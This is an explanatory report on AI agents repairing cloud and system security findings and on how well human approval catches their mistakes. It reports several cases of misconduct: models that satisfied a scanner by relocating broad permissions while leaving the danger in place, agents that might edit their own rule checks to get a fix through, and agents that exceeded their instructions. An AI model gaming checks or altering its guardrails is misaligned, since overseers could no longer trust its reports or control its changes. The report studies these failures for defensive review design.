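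Retries helped most with settings that allowed public access, raising the pass rate across the three models from 17 to 94 per cent. The files came from Checkov's own test suite and belonged to no real business, so closing public access always counted as correct. An agent that retries until the scan passes would block public access to a website's storage bucket as reliably as to one holding passport data, even though the website needs that access.

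### When the finding disappears but the danger may not

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested three older models on 96 Terraform repairs each, with one attempt per repair, and checked more than whether the original finding was gone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed the reported problem in 83.3 per cent of cases, but only 10.4 per cent of its repaired files had no Checkov findings. Terraform could produce a plan, a preview of the changes it would make, for only 39.6 per cent. Many of the failures came from missing parts of the test environment, not from the repairs. When the researchers supplied substitutes, the number of real-world files with a plan they could compare rose from 14 to 45 out of 68.

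Human raters judged that ten of the original 14 repairs, or 71 per cent, had satisfied the scanner without removing the danger. In nine of them, according to the paper, the model had moved a permission covering every resource to a place the scanner didn't check instead of removing it.

That rate is unreliable. The raters found no such case among the 31 repairs that became testable later, which lowers the share to 22 per cent of 45. All nine cases also involve one check, CKV2_AWS_11, which the paper says detects overly broad permissions. Checkov's documentation says it tests whether virtual networks record their traffic. The nine cases need re-examining before anyone relies on them. An approver can still guard against this kind of failure by checking what the repaired policy allows, regardless of what the scanner reports.

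Repeated fixes can also undo earlier protections. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied 5,968 sequences in which models from late 2024 wrote Terraform files and revised them for up to five rounds. In 13.8 per cent of sequences by their broad count, and 3.3 per cent by their strict count, a security check passed before a round of revision and failed after it.

The counts differ because one file can define several resources. Suppose a file defines two encrypted buckets and a revision removes the encryption from one. The strict count misses this because the check still passes for the other bucket. The broad count includes it, but also includes a file in which one bucket was always encrypted and the other never was, even though nothing got worse. Agyekum and Santos prefer the strict figure, but the true rate is probably between the two. An approver can avoid the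 problem by comparing scanner results for each resource separately.

In the broad count, 79 per cent of the regressions came after the model restructured the file by adding, removing or replacing whole resources. This is another reason to keep fixes narrow. The researchers recommend stopping after the third round.

### What a formal check proves

An access policy states who may do what to which resource. Because policies follow strict rules, a program called a solver can translate them into logic and prove how they will treat a request, without sending it to a live system.

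*CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) combines a solver with a language model to repair policies for Amazon Web Services (AWS). It starts with a faulty policy and a list of requests that the policy must allow or deny. The solver identifies the statements that cause wrong decisions, the model rewrites the policy, and the solver checks the result. This process repeats up to five times.

The researchers collected 282 faulty policies from an AWS help forum. Companies keep their request records private, so a program generated the lists of requests from the policies. The table shows how often the repaired policy treated every listed request correctly.

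| Requests in the list | With the solver's fault report | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.0% | 48.2% |
| 20 | 60.3% | 52.8% |
| 30 | 54.3% | 22.3% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 0% |

The collapse at 50 requests may be due more to the model than the method, because these results come from CodeLlama 7B, which is small and old. Its failed repairs included policies that dropped a restriction on internet addresses or named a placeholder account instead of the right user. Both errors are worth checking for in any AI-written policy.

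When a repair succeeds, the solver has proved that the policy gives the specified answer to each listed request, but it has proved nothing about other requests. For example, if the list requires that the payroll manager can read the salary file and that an outsider can't, a policy that lets every employee read the file satisfies both requirements. In a separate test on similar requests that the tool hadn't received, the repaired policies were right 84.9 per cent of the time.

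A solver can also compare two whole policies. For Cedar, an access-policy language, it can prove that a new policy allows nothing the old one denied, or return a request that only the new policy allows. AutoCedar, by Vatsa and colleagues, uses such comparisons to write policies from plain-language requirements. A person or a model first approves small statements, each tied to a sentence in the requirements. AutoCedar uses these statements to calculate which requests the policy must allow and the most it may allow, and a model then writes a policy within those limits. In 200 cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178 (89.0 per cent), compared with 132 (66.0 per cent) when the same model wrote the policy directly.

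Even this approach depends on what the reviewers approve. In one of the researchers' examples, a musician wants her band to be able to download her new album. If the system records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download it. Every later check uses the same role, so none can reveal the mistake. The reviewer has to notice that the system should record which band each album belongs to.

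A formal check therefore proves that a policy meets a written specification, and someone who knows the business must judge whether the specification is right. If the specification for the website's bucket prohibits public access, a solver can prove that the fix meets it even though the fix will take the website offline.

### Hardening a live machine from a checklist

Some agents apply fixes directly to a running machine. In *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026), a group of agents did this on three virtual machines running Rocky Linux, using security checklists from the US Defense Information Systems Agency. One agent sorted the findings, another proposed and applied fixes, and two more assessed their quality and safety. A scanner then checked whether each finding was gone, and the repair agent had up to three attempts.

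The best of the six models, gpt-oss-120b, fixed 110 of 150 findings (73.3 per cent) on the machine with the most findings, 32 of 60 on the next machine and four of 13 on the one with the fewest. The paper reports about 250 initial findings for the first machine and doesn't explain why the results cover only 150. If the other 100 remained unfixed, the success rate on that machine would be about 44 per cent.

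The system has some useful safeguards. A fixed filter excludes every rule about disk partitions and file systems, because a mistake there could destroy data or stop the machine from starting. The repair agent's instructions forbid changes that block remote login, and the safety agent's instructions require it to confirm that critical services, such as remote login, audit logging and the firewall, are still running.

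These checks don't show whether the machine still does its job. Suppose a warehouse computer receives orders through an old file-transfer service that the checklist prohibits. The agent removes the service, the scanner reports success and all the critical services keep running, but orders stop arriving. Hamara and colleagues leave it to future work to make the reviewing agents consider each machine's own software, expand human approval and add a formal way to undo changes.

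The repair agent is also instructed to go ahead with its best plan if reviewers have rejected three, even though the paper describes the two reviewing agents as a gate that every fix must pass. A team that copies this design should instead stop the change after the third rejection and send it to a person.

### Separating required settings from accidental ones

*JAF* (Judge Agent Forest; Garg, Cheezum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could distinguish risky settings that a program needs from accidental ones. The test used 315 machines and other cloud resources, each with one to 54 reported misconfigurations. For each resource, the model had to name the software that needed any of these settings and the settings it needed.

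Whether a fix is correct can depend on a machine's role. A distributed storage system may need privileged access to disks on worker machines. It doesn't need that access on a bastion host, a guarded entry point that runs only administrators' tools. Removing the privilege everywhere would break the storage system, while exempting every machine with storage software would leave the bastion host exposed.

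One session of the model wrote an analysis and another reviewed it. In the standard set-up, the reviewer saw one resource at a time. In the new set-up, it also saw the analyses of eight other resources, four of which named some of the same software. The same model then judged each final answer ten times, with a different selection of other resources each time. The answer's score was the share of judgements that accepted it.

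Answers from the new set-up scored higher and varied less. But no person checked them, and the grader may have favoured the new set-up because both used the same kind of comparison. The experiment is therefore better evidence of consistency than of correctness. Comparison can also miss a shared mistake. If a company gave all its storage machines the same unnecessary privilege, each would look normal beside the others.

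The score is still useful for deciding which answers to send to a person. If the model accepts an answer in five of ten attempts, the software's owner should review it. The software's documentation is better evidence than the model's output, even when the output is the same on every attempt.

### A logging fix that costs $5,000 a month

In this constructed example, a scanner reports "logging disabled" on a bucket that stores pictures for a popular app. An agent responds by recording every access to every file. The finding disappears, the app keeps working and nobody loses access. The bucket receives 5 billion requests a month, and AWS charged $0.10 for every 100,000 of these records in July 2026:

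5,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × $0.10 = $5,000 a month

That is $60,000 a year, and storing and searching the records costs extra.

The company may not need all of these records. AWS delivers the first copy of those showing who changed the bucket's settings for free. To find out who altered or deleted files, the company can leave out ordinary reads. If changes to files make up 2 per cent of requests, the bill would fall to $100 a month. AWS also offers five-minute summaries, but it charges for them on top of the full records, which would add $1,500 a month here.

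Spending $5,000 a month to log every read is probably a waste for a bucket of public pictures, but it could be reasonable for medical records because the company might need to know each time they are read.

### Five checks before applying a change

The approver should first find out who uses the access now. The existing permissions are poor evidence of this. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) analysed 789 open-source applications made of small functions that run in AWS. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. Permissions that cover whole groups of actions inflate the average, and slightly more than half of the applications had no excess. In one task-management application, each of five functions had six permissions for a database and used only one.

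Access records are better evidence, but the free AWS history covers only 90 days and doesn't include reads of individual files. Recording every access to the busy picture bucket for one week would cost about $1,170. Even then, the records would miss a program that runs once a year for an audit, so the approver should also ask the service owner.

The second check is a dry run. Terraform's plan lists what the tool would create, change or destroy, and an approver should question any destruction that the fix doesn't need. The plan doesn't show whether a website's visitors would lose access. For a change to an operating system, the team can apply the fix to a copy of the machine and run its usual software there.

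Next, the approver should compare the requests the system allows before and after the change. A fix meant to tighten access should normally allow nothing new, and it should remove only access the business is willing to lose. A solver can make this comparison for some policy languages. If no solver is available, the team can replay a sample of recorded requests in a policy simulator, which Alsaid and colleagues also recommend for finding broad permissions that survive a repair. For the website's bucket, the list of lost requests would include "anyone can read the home page", which the service owner would recognise immediately.

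As with the password fix, the cost estimate should use the system's real traffic at a busy time. It should also include charges from other services the change brings into use, such as storage for the new records.

Finally, the team needs a tested way to undo the fix. It should save the old settings and keep an administrator account that the change can't affect, in case the fix locks everyone else out. Restoring the old file is enough to make the website's bucket public again. But if Terraform has destroyed a database, the old file will only create an empty one, and the team will need a backup to recover the data.

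## Telling the agent about costs, policies and intended behaviour beforehand

If a correct fix goes wrong because the agent lacked context, the obvious remedy is to write the context down. Once the agent has a file with requirements such as a 500-millisecond limit on logins or a website bucket that must stay public, it can take them into account in every fix. A person who checks each fix against the same requirements would then add little. This is probably the strongest objection to human approval. Written rules also apply when no approver is available, and an approver may lack context too, for example because they have never read the customer's contract.

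*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for telling the agent beforehand. The study used 100 programming tasks based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A task counted as passed only if the finished software passed every acceptance test. With only the client's incomplete first request and some project files, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 per cent of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5 per cent. With the complete requirements, they passed 75 and 71 per cent.

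So written context can make a large difference, but more than a quarter of the tasks still failed on average when no context was missing. The tasks also involved new software, not security fixes. The researchers could compile the requirements from recorded conversations between clients and freelancers, whereas someone writing down context for future security fixes has to guess which facts will matter.

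### What each kind of record can carry

Many coding agents read a project instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of a session. The file can include business constraints such as a budget or a notice period. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects that already had such files. The developers' files improved the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Across the whole study, instruction files raised the cost of running the agents by more than 20 per cent.

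This is weaker evidence against instruction files than it looks, because every agent also received a precise, detailed task description that left little for the file to add. The tests also measured whether the code worked, not whether it suited a business. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents followed the files' instructions well, and they recommend including only what the project's general documentation lacks, such as unusual conventions and non-functional requirements. Many business limits would count as non-functional requirements, which cover matters such as speed and running cost.

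Agents may follow other kinds of rules less reliably. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, agents often broke projects' contribution policies. Wheeler also thinks AI is poor at applying specific local context, but did not measure this.

A long file can be split up. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compares loading the whole file every time with giving the agent a hint about where to look things up. The hint keeps the prompt short, but the agent will look up a policy only if it recognises that the policy is relevant to the fix.

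Other records suit particular kinds of context. The entries below are invented, apart from the PHP test.

| Record | Example entry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Visitors may run any code in their own isolated environment. Reaching another visitor's files is an attack. | Whether a protection is worth its cost |
| Register of accepted risks | The imaging server may use old encryption until 31 March, if the imaging machine stays on a separate network. | Whether the machine is still on that network |
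| Test of intended behaviour | range(9.9, '0') returns a list of numbers. | Any behaviour without a test |
| Cost limit | Password hashing may use at most 50 processor cores at the busiest time. | Whether a greater benefit would justify spending more |
| Enforced policy rule | Only buckets on the public list may allow anonymous reading. | Whether a bucket belongs on the list |

A cost limit is more useful when a program can check whether a fix exceeds it. At 200 logins a second, 50 cores allow 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25 seconds per hash. In the earlier password example, a bcrypt cost factor of 12 takes 0.2 seconds, which is within the limit, while 13 takes 0.4 seconds and exceeds it. The program needs only the time per hash on the production servers and the number of logins in the busiest period.

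### Telling a model a rule and enforcing it

An instruction in a prompt makes an acceptable fix more likely but doesn't guarantee one. An enforced rule is a separate program or permission setting that blocks a forbidden change regardless of the model's instructions. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) calls asking a model to write tests first "a suggestion" and setting a minimum level of test coverage in the build tool "a gate."

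Koul and colleagues at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks were preparing an AI-built video tool for wider use when the AI recommended making a storage bucket public. When they questioned this, it replied that every company does it, and it offered a secure alternative only after they firmly refused. People caught this mistake and a second one, in which a service account received a role that let it create access tokens for databases and other resources the task didn't involve.

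The team then wrote a file of security rules that loads at the start of every AI coding session, and added automatic checks. They want the model to decline a forbidden request and explain why, and the checks to catch the problem if the model doesn't. The article describes one team's experience and doesn't report how often either measure worked.

For the two storage buckets in the previous section, the company could keep a list of buckets that must be public. The deployment pipeline would reject any change that makes an unlisted bucket public or a listed one private. The fix that protects the passport scans would pass, and the one that takes the website offline would fail. An agent that has read the list would probably get both right, and the pipeline would catch any mistakes.

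This works only if the agent can't edit the list or the program that checks it. If it can, it may change a rule to get a fix through instead of correcting the fix. The team should keep both under an account the agent can't use.

Enforced rules can cover only what a program can test. A pipeline can block the removal of an old interface until it finds a customer notice dated at least 30 days earlier, but it can't easily check whether the notice explained the change well enough for customers to prepare.

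### Good and bad information in the 1Password study

More context helps only if it is correct. In a study for 1Password, Mierczuk and colleagues varied how accurate and complete their prompts were, and their results suggest that wrong information hurts more than correct information helps.

Published accounts use two measures: a "fix-success rate" and the share of clean fixes, which close the vulnerability without side effects. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports the fix-success rate without defining it. It must be the broader measure because it is about twice as high. The clean-fix rate for correct guidance comes from 1Password's web page, and the rates for the other two conditions come from 山下's article on the revised paper.

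| Guidance on the fix | Fix-success rate | Clean fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% |

1Password's web page gives a clean-fix rate of 15 per cent for wrong information, about twice the 7.4 per cent in the table. The page's figure may be the broader rate, 15.2 per cent, mislabelled as the clean-fix rate. It may also cover more prompts, because the page includes incorrect information about the root cause, while the table's figure covers only fix suggestions that were plausible but wrong.

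Correct guidance raised results on the broader measure by about 15 percentage points compared with no guidance, and wrong guidance lowered them by about 35. Underhill writes that models often followed flawed instructions even when the results of running the code contradicted them. More detailed prompts raised the fix-success rate from 51.8 to 76.3 per cent but did little to prevent new vulnerabilities.

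The exact values are uncertain because the automatic grading was unreliable, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a 50-point gap between correct and wrong guidance. Even flyingpenguin, in a post hostile to the study, accepts that the effect is real.

The prompts contained technical information about the flaw and its repair, not budgets or contracts. Outdated business rules could well mislead an agent in the same way, and the mistake would be harder to discover, because a test can contradict a wrong diagnosis but can't reveal that a customer renegotiated a contract last month. Teams should therefore give each business rule in their instruction files a date and a source. They should also leave guesses out of these files, which is what the researchers advise for fix guidance, according to Underhill.

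### Letting the agent ask

An agent could also ask for the context it lacks. OpenAI's guide says Codex can look up missing technical details in the code but should ask before guessing a product policy or an intended security invariant. The guide also lists what users should supply, such as the attacker's input, the affected files and a command for checking the fix. Nearly everything on the list is technical, so an agent will often have to ask about policy.

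In an automated pipeline, there may be nobody to answer the agent's questions. The CI/CD run that OpenAI describes has no step for them, but it lets Codex explain why it couldn't fix a finding. A team could instruct Codex to treat a missing policy decision as one of those reasons. Codex would then report the question to a person instead of basing a fix on a guess.

Agents can recover much of the missing information by asking for it. In a third version of their experiment, Li and colleagues let the agents question a simulated client before writing any code.

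| Model | First request only | After questioning the client | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62 per cent of the gap between the first and last columns for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52 per cent for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that could ask questions, passing 67 per cent of the tasks.

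An agent can misunderstand a requirement even after the client explains it. In a separate run, the researchers asked each agent to explain what the client wanted. Of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, the agents got 2.8 to 6.4 per cent wrong, depending on the model. For 6.1 to 7.8 per cent of all requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly but wrote software that failed the matching tests. An approver therefore still has to check the code, even when the agent's answer is sensible.

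The conditions were also unusually good for asking questions. The agents had instructions to clarify important details, the simulated client had the complete requirements, and another model checked each reply before the agent saw it. A real service owner may be unavailable or may not know the answer.

More importantly, the experiment doesn't measure whether an agent would notice by itself that it needed to ask. A client's vague request for new software is obviously incomplete, but a bcrypt setting of 10 looks like an ordinary weakness with an ordinary fix, and nothing in the code would prompt an agent to ask about refunds.

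According to *CONTRA* (2026), agents can also ask unnecessary questions, which the requirements already answer or which are irrelevant to the task. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, has a model write several programs for the same request and asks about differences in their behaviour, but it produces many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour and uses each reply to choose the next question or stop. With all four agents tested on programming problems with unclear requirements, it had the best F1 score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary questions.

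The idea would work for PHP's range() function. An agent could write both the developers' fix and the defensive one, run them on range(9.9, '0'), and find that one returns a list while the other reports an error. It could then ask the maintainers whether the function should accept a mix of numbers and text, a question they could answer in seconds. The method would miss the bcrypt problem if it compared only whether users could log in, because logins succeed at either setting.

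### What written context leaves unsolved

Some context is missing because nobody thought of it. The clients in Li and colleagues' source conversations were paying thousands of dollars and had good reason to be thorough. Even so, of the requirements that emerged after the first request, about 31 per cent on average came up only after the first quarter of the conversation. A company whose internal sites accidentally depend on a cookie flaw is even less likely to record this, because it may find out only when a fix breaks the login.

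Other context changes after someone has written it down. If peak traffic grows from 200 to 400 logins a second, bcrypt at cost 12 will need 80 cores, but a check that still assumes 200 will approve it under the 50-core limit. Reading the login rate from live monitoring solves this. Contracts and equipment replacement plans seldom have a live feed, so each rule about them needs an owner and a review date.

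Rules can also conflict. A hospital's general policy might forbid old encryption everywhere, while its register of accepted risks allows it on the imaging server until March. The hospital can settle this in advance by letting a specific exception override a general rule until the exception expires. But if a regulator then orders all hospitals to remove the old encryption by February, no order of precedence will settle what to do. An agent can point out the conflict and estimate the cost of each option, but someone has to decide whether to replace the machine early, stop using it for a month or ask the regulator for more time.

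Even if the records were complete and current, someone who can answer for the result would still have to decide whether to spend $54,000 a year on stronger password hashing or accept the weaker setting. A manager can make some of these decisions beforehand, for example by allowing any fix that adds less than $500 a month and affects no contract, but those decisions cover only the cases that the manager had in mind.

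### Turning a rejection into a rule

When an approver rejects a technically correct fix, the reason is context that the agent didn't have or didn't use. If the team records that context in a usable form, the same issue need not come up again. This depends on the approver giving a clear reason, and nearly half of the rejections that Rabbi and colleagues studied lacked one.

Suppose the approver turns down bcrypt at cost 14 because it needs 160 cores. The team could proceed as follows:

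1. Write the reason in one sentence and have the service owner confirm it: "We can't pay for more than 50 cores for password hashing."
2. Decide how widely it applies. This limit belongs to one website, not to every system that uses bcrypt.
3. Put the rule in the instruction file so the agent can propose a suitable setting the first time.
4. Add an automatic check if a program can test the rule, and keep it where the agent can't change it.
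5. Try the rule on old fixes. It should block cost 14, which needs 160 cores, and allow cost 12, which needs 40.
6. Name an owner and a review date.

The second and fifth steps guard against rules that are too broad. "Never raise the bcrypt cost" would also have prevented the mistake, but it would block cost 12 and every later improvement. Similarly, a company that responded to the website outage with "never make a bucket private" would leave its customers' passport scans exposed.

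Some reasons for rejecting a fix can't be turned into an automated check. For example, an approver might reject a fix because it would affect a customer during a difficult migration. The team can record the customer's name and the migration's expected end date, and have the pipeline send any fix that affects that customer to the account manager for a decision.

If an approver later rejects another fix for the same reason, the team should find out whether the agent ignored the instruction, the check missed the case or the rule was wrong. Adding a second rule about the same thing would only make a conflict more likely.

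## What human reviewers catch and miss

A rejection can become a rule only if an approver notices a problem, and people often don't. In one large test of commands rather than fixes, paid testers approved 86 per cent of the clearly dangerous commands planted in their work. Evidence about fixes is scarcer and more mixed. The two reviewers in Iranmanesh and colleagues' study accepted patches that failed a hidden proof of concept (PoC), whereas the trained raters in Wang and colleagues' study caught patches that fixed only a symptom and that every automatic check had missed. The task and the time a team gives its reviewers probably matter as much as having a reviewer at all.

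### How people choose between two AI-written patches

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on why people prefer one security patch to another. The participants, 111 master's students and 14 professionals, each studied four real vulnerabilities in Java programs: two infinite loops, a flaw that let an archive write files outside its target folder, and one that let an XML document pull in private files.

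For each vulnerability, participants rated two patches, chose one and explained their choice. They didn't know that GPT-4o had written one patch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a human had written one of the patches and a language model the other, and let them choose again. In half of the cases, the researchers attributed the chosen patch to the human. After excluding people who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks, they were left with 372 choices from 79 students and all 14 professionals.

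Four of the ratings predicted the first choice. Each extra point (out of five) that a patch received over its rival for preserving existing functionality multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.6, which would raise the chance from 50 to about 72 per cent if the two patches were otherwise evenly matched. An extra point multiplied the odds by 2.5 for understanding how the patch removed the vulnerability, 2.1 for believing that it did so, and 1.9 for thinking it needed no further changes.

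Participants emphasised different things in their own explanations. They mentioned security in 45 per cent of them, ease of understanding in 36 per cent, and preserving the program's behaviour in only 7 per cent. A review form that asks directly about behaviour may therefore reveal a concern that reviewers have but don't write down.

Professionals mentioned security in 27 per cent of their explanations, and students in 49 per cent. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken correctness for granted because the instructions said that both patches had passed the relevant tests. If so, telling experts that a patch passed its tests can make them less likely to look for faults that the tests miss.

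The table shows how often participants changed their choice after learning the supposed author.

| | Chosen patch labelled human | Chosen patch labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 30 of 158 (19.0%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| All | 12 of 186 (6.5%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

The AI label made students about three times as likely to switch. It made no difference among the professionals, but 14 people are too few to show that experience removes the bias. Some participants may also have switched because they had a second look at the code, and 73 per cent of the explanations given after the announcement didn't discuss the patch's origin.

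A label can also make people more willing to accept a patch. Iannone and colleagues cite an experiment by Papotti and colleagues in which reviewers accepted patches from a specialised security tool more readily than those from a general repair tool. A team could reduce both effects by hiding the patch's author until the reviewer has made a first judgement.

The experiment measured participants' preferences, not their ability to catch errors. The researchers had checked all eight patches by hand and judged them correct, so a participant who switched was replacing one working fix with another. They propose a follow-up in which some participants start from patches that look right but are wrong.

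### Relying on an assistant

People can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) looked for its effects in a pilot study of people repairing vulnerable Python programs.

Eight PhD students each repaired two programs by hand and two with help from GPT-4o-mini. They had 20 minutes per program and could run a visible set of tests as often as they liked. When they submitted a fix, hidden tests checked whether the flaw could still be exploited in other ways. The researchers called a submission a fake fix if it passed the functional tests but failed at least one security test.

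| | By hand | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 15.59 minutes | 13.82 minutes |
| Median time | 18.00 minutes | 13.98 minutes |
| Passed the functional tests | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Passed all security tests | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |

The pilot is too small to be conclusive. Biolo and colleagues expected more fake fixes with the assistant and found two fewer, but that difference could easily be chance. The time limit also makes the averages too low, perhaps more so for the assisted attempts, because more of them ran out of time. The researchers plan a main study with 60 freelance developers and 30 minutes per program.

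The participants' comments are more useful to an approver. They said they understood little about the database systems involved, so they relied on the assistant and trusted its output with little checking.

Warnings may not stop people from relying on insecure AI recommendations. Biolo and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT manipulated to recommend MD5, an insecure hashing method. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the participants' reliance on it. In another experiment, by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Biolo and colleagues also cite two other studies that found little difference or a benefit from AI on a harder problem, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

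All these people were writing code rather than approving it, but the results help explain why the students in Iannone and colleagues' experiment distrusted AI while Biolo and colleagues' participants relied on it. The students could switch to a supposedly human-written patch without extra work, whereas the other group would have had to do the work themselves. An approver facing a long queue of AI-written fixes is usually in the second group's situation.

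### What happens to agents' security pull requests

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, of which maintainers had closed 1,130. They compared these with agents' other pull requests and with people's pull requests to some of the same projects.

| Pull requests | Merged, of those closed | Median time to close |
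|---|---|---|
| Agents, security-related | 61.5% | 3.92 hours |
| Agents, other | 77.3% | 0.11 hours |
| People, security-related | 79.2% | 7.00 hours |
| People, other | 83.5% | 4.41 hours |

The security-related group includes new security features and configuration changes as well as repairs. Changes that fixed a vulnerability had an even lower merge rate, at 53.9 per cent.

Siddiq and colleagues interpret the lower merge rate and longer delay as signs of closer scrutiny. Agents' security pull requests also received more comments, 2.5 on average compared with 1.0 for the others. But size explains most of the gap in merge rates. The researchers divided the pull requests into three groups by the length of their descriptions:

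| Length of description | Security-related, merged | Other, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

Three-quarters of the security-related pull requests were in the longest group, which lowered their overall rate. The comparison between agents and people doesn't adjust for size, so it doesn't show that reviewers hold agents to a higher standard.

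None of these figures measures how many faults reviewers caught. A maintainer can merge a faulty fix or reject a correct one. Time to close also includes time when nobody was reading the pull request. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), the median wait for a first human review of Claude Code's pull requests was 12.6 hours.

Half of the security pull requests from OpenAI's Codex closed within about four minutes, and maintainers merged 87 per cent of those they closed. Nobody could reproduce a flaw, find its root cause and try variants of the attack in four minutes, although the person who started the agent may have done some of this beforehand.

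Agents' pull requests often have no recorded human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4 per cent of agents' pull requests had none. In the projects studied for *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71 per cent of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but in 58 per cent of those cases all the reviewers were agents. Only about 30 per cent of the total therefore had a recorded human review. Maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that humans reviewed is probably higher.

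Siddiq and colleagues used the same collection of pull requests as Rabbi and colleagues' study of rejections, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. The data also end in 2025, before the current agents appeared.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

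If nearly all the commands are harmless, a careful user should approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Measuring attention requires including a command that the user ought to refuse.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports a test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 143 times (13.6 per cent). An automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

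The testers also added little to the classifier's protection, refusing only six commands that it would have allowed. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, if either could have blocked a command.

The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

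Several features of the test limit how far its results apply to reviewing fixes. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake, and Anthropic was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. A permission request also interrupts other work and is usually answered quickly, whereas a reviewer opens a pull request to judge it. On the other hand, a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a missing condition in a patch.

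People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A fix is probably more like a plan than a permission request, because it describes a whole change. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

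In an earlier evaluation, the classifier also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Whether someone has authorised a risky change depends on context, and Anthropic says the classifier is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

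In another Anthropic study, summarised in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, experienced users let the agent run without approvals in more than 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They may be saving their attention for the moments that need it, although the summary doesn't cover whether they interrupted at the right times.

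### The hours that 1,000 fixes take

At 16 minutes per fix, one person would need about 267 hours to review 1,000 fixes, or almost seven 40-hour weeks.

The 16-minute figure is an assumption, close to the average time Biolo and colleagues' participants spent writing a fix by hand rather than reviewing one. Iannone and colleagues' participants took an average of 68 minutes to complete the whole questionnaire, or about 17 minutes per pair of patches, including the ratings and written explanations. They worked with flaws confined to a single file and didn't have to run anything. Reviewing a complex fix would take much longer if the reviewer had to rebuild the program and trace the root cause.

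The value of those hours depends on how many faults the reviewer catches. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 fixes are faulty. A reviewer who catches 60 spends about four and a half hours per catch. If the reviewer is tired and catches only 14, each catch takes 19 hours, and the reviewer approves the other 86 faulty fixes. Those approvals may do harm if they persuade other people that they needn't check.

### Giving reviewers better evidence and less to read

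*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) leaves to future research the question of which evidence improves the review of AI-written pull requests. Most advice on review design therefore rests on indirect evidence, but some of it is easy to try.

Reviewers should see the test results beside the change, with enough detail to interpret them. At the financial technology start-up described in *Who Approved This?* (2026), an engineer reviewing an agent's pull request found a test that had passed in the automated pipeline but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine, and called the result "green by luck". A useful summary would include the command, the number of runs, the results on both the old and the new code, and any behaviour that no test covers. A green tick alone may encourage the kind of assumption that Iannone and colleagues suspected among the professionals they studied.

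The reviewer should also write down the root cause in one sentence, ideally before reading the agent's explanation. Wang and colleagues' raters had to do something similar, but no comparison group worked without a written statement, so the benefit of writing one is unproven.

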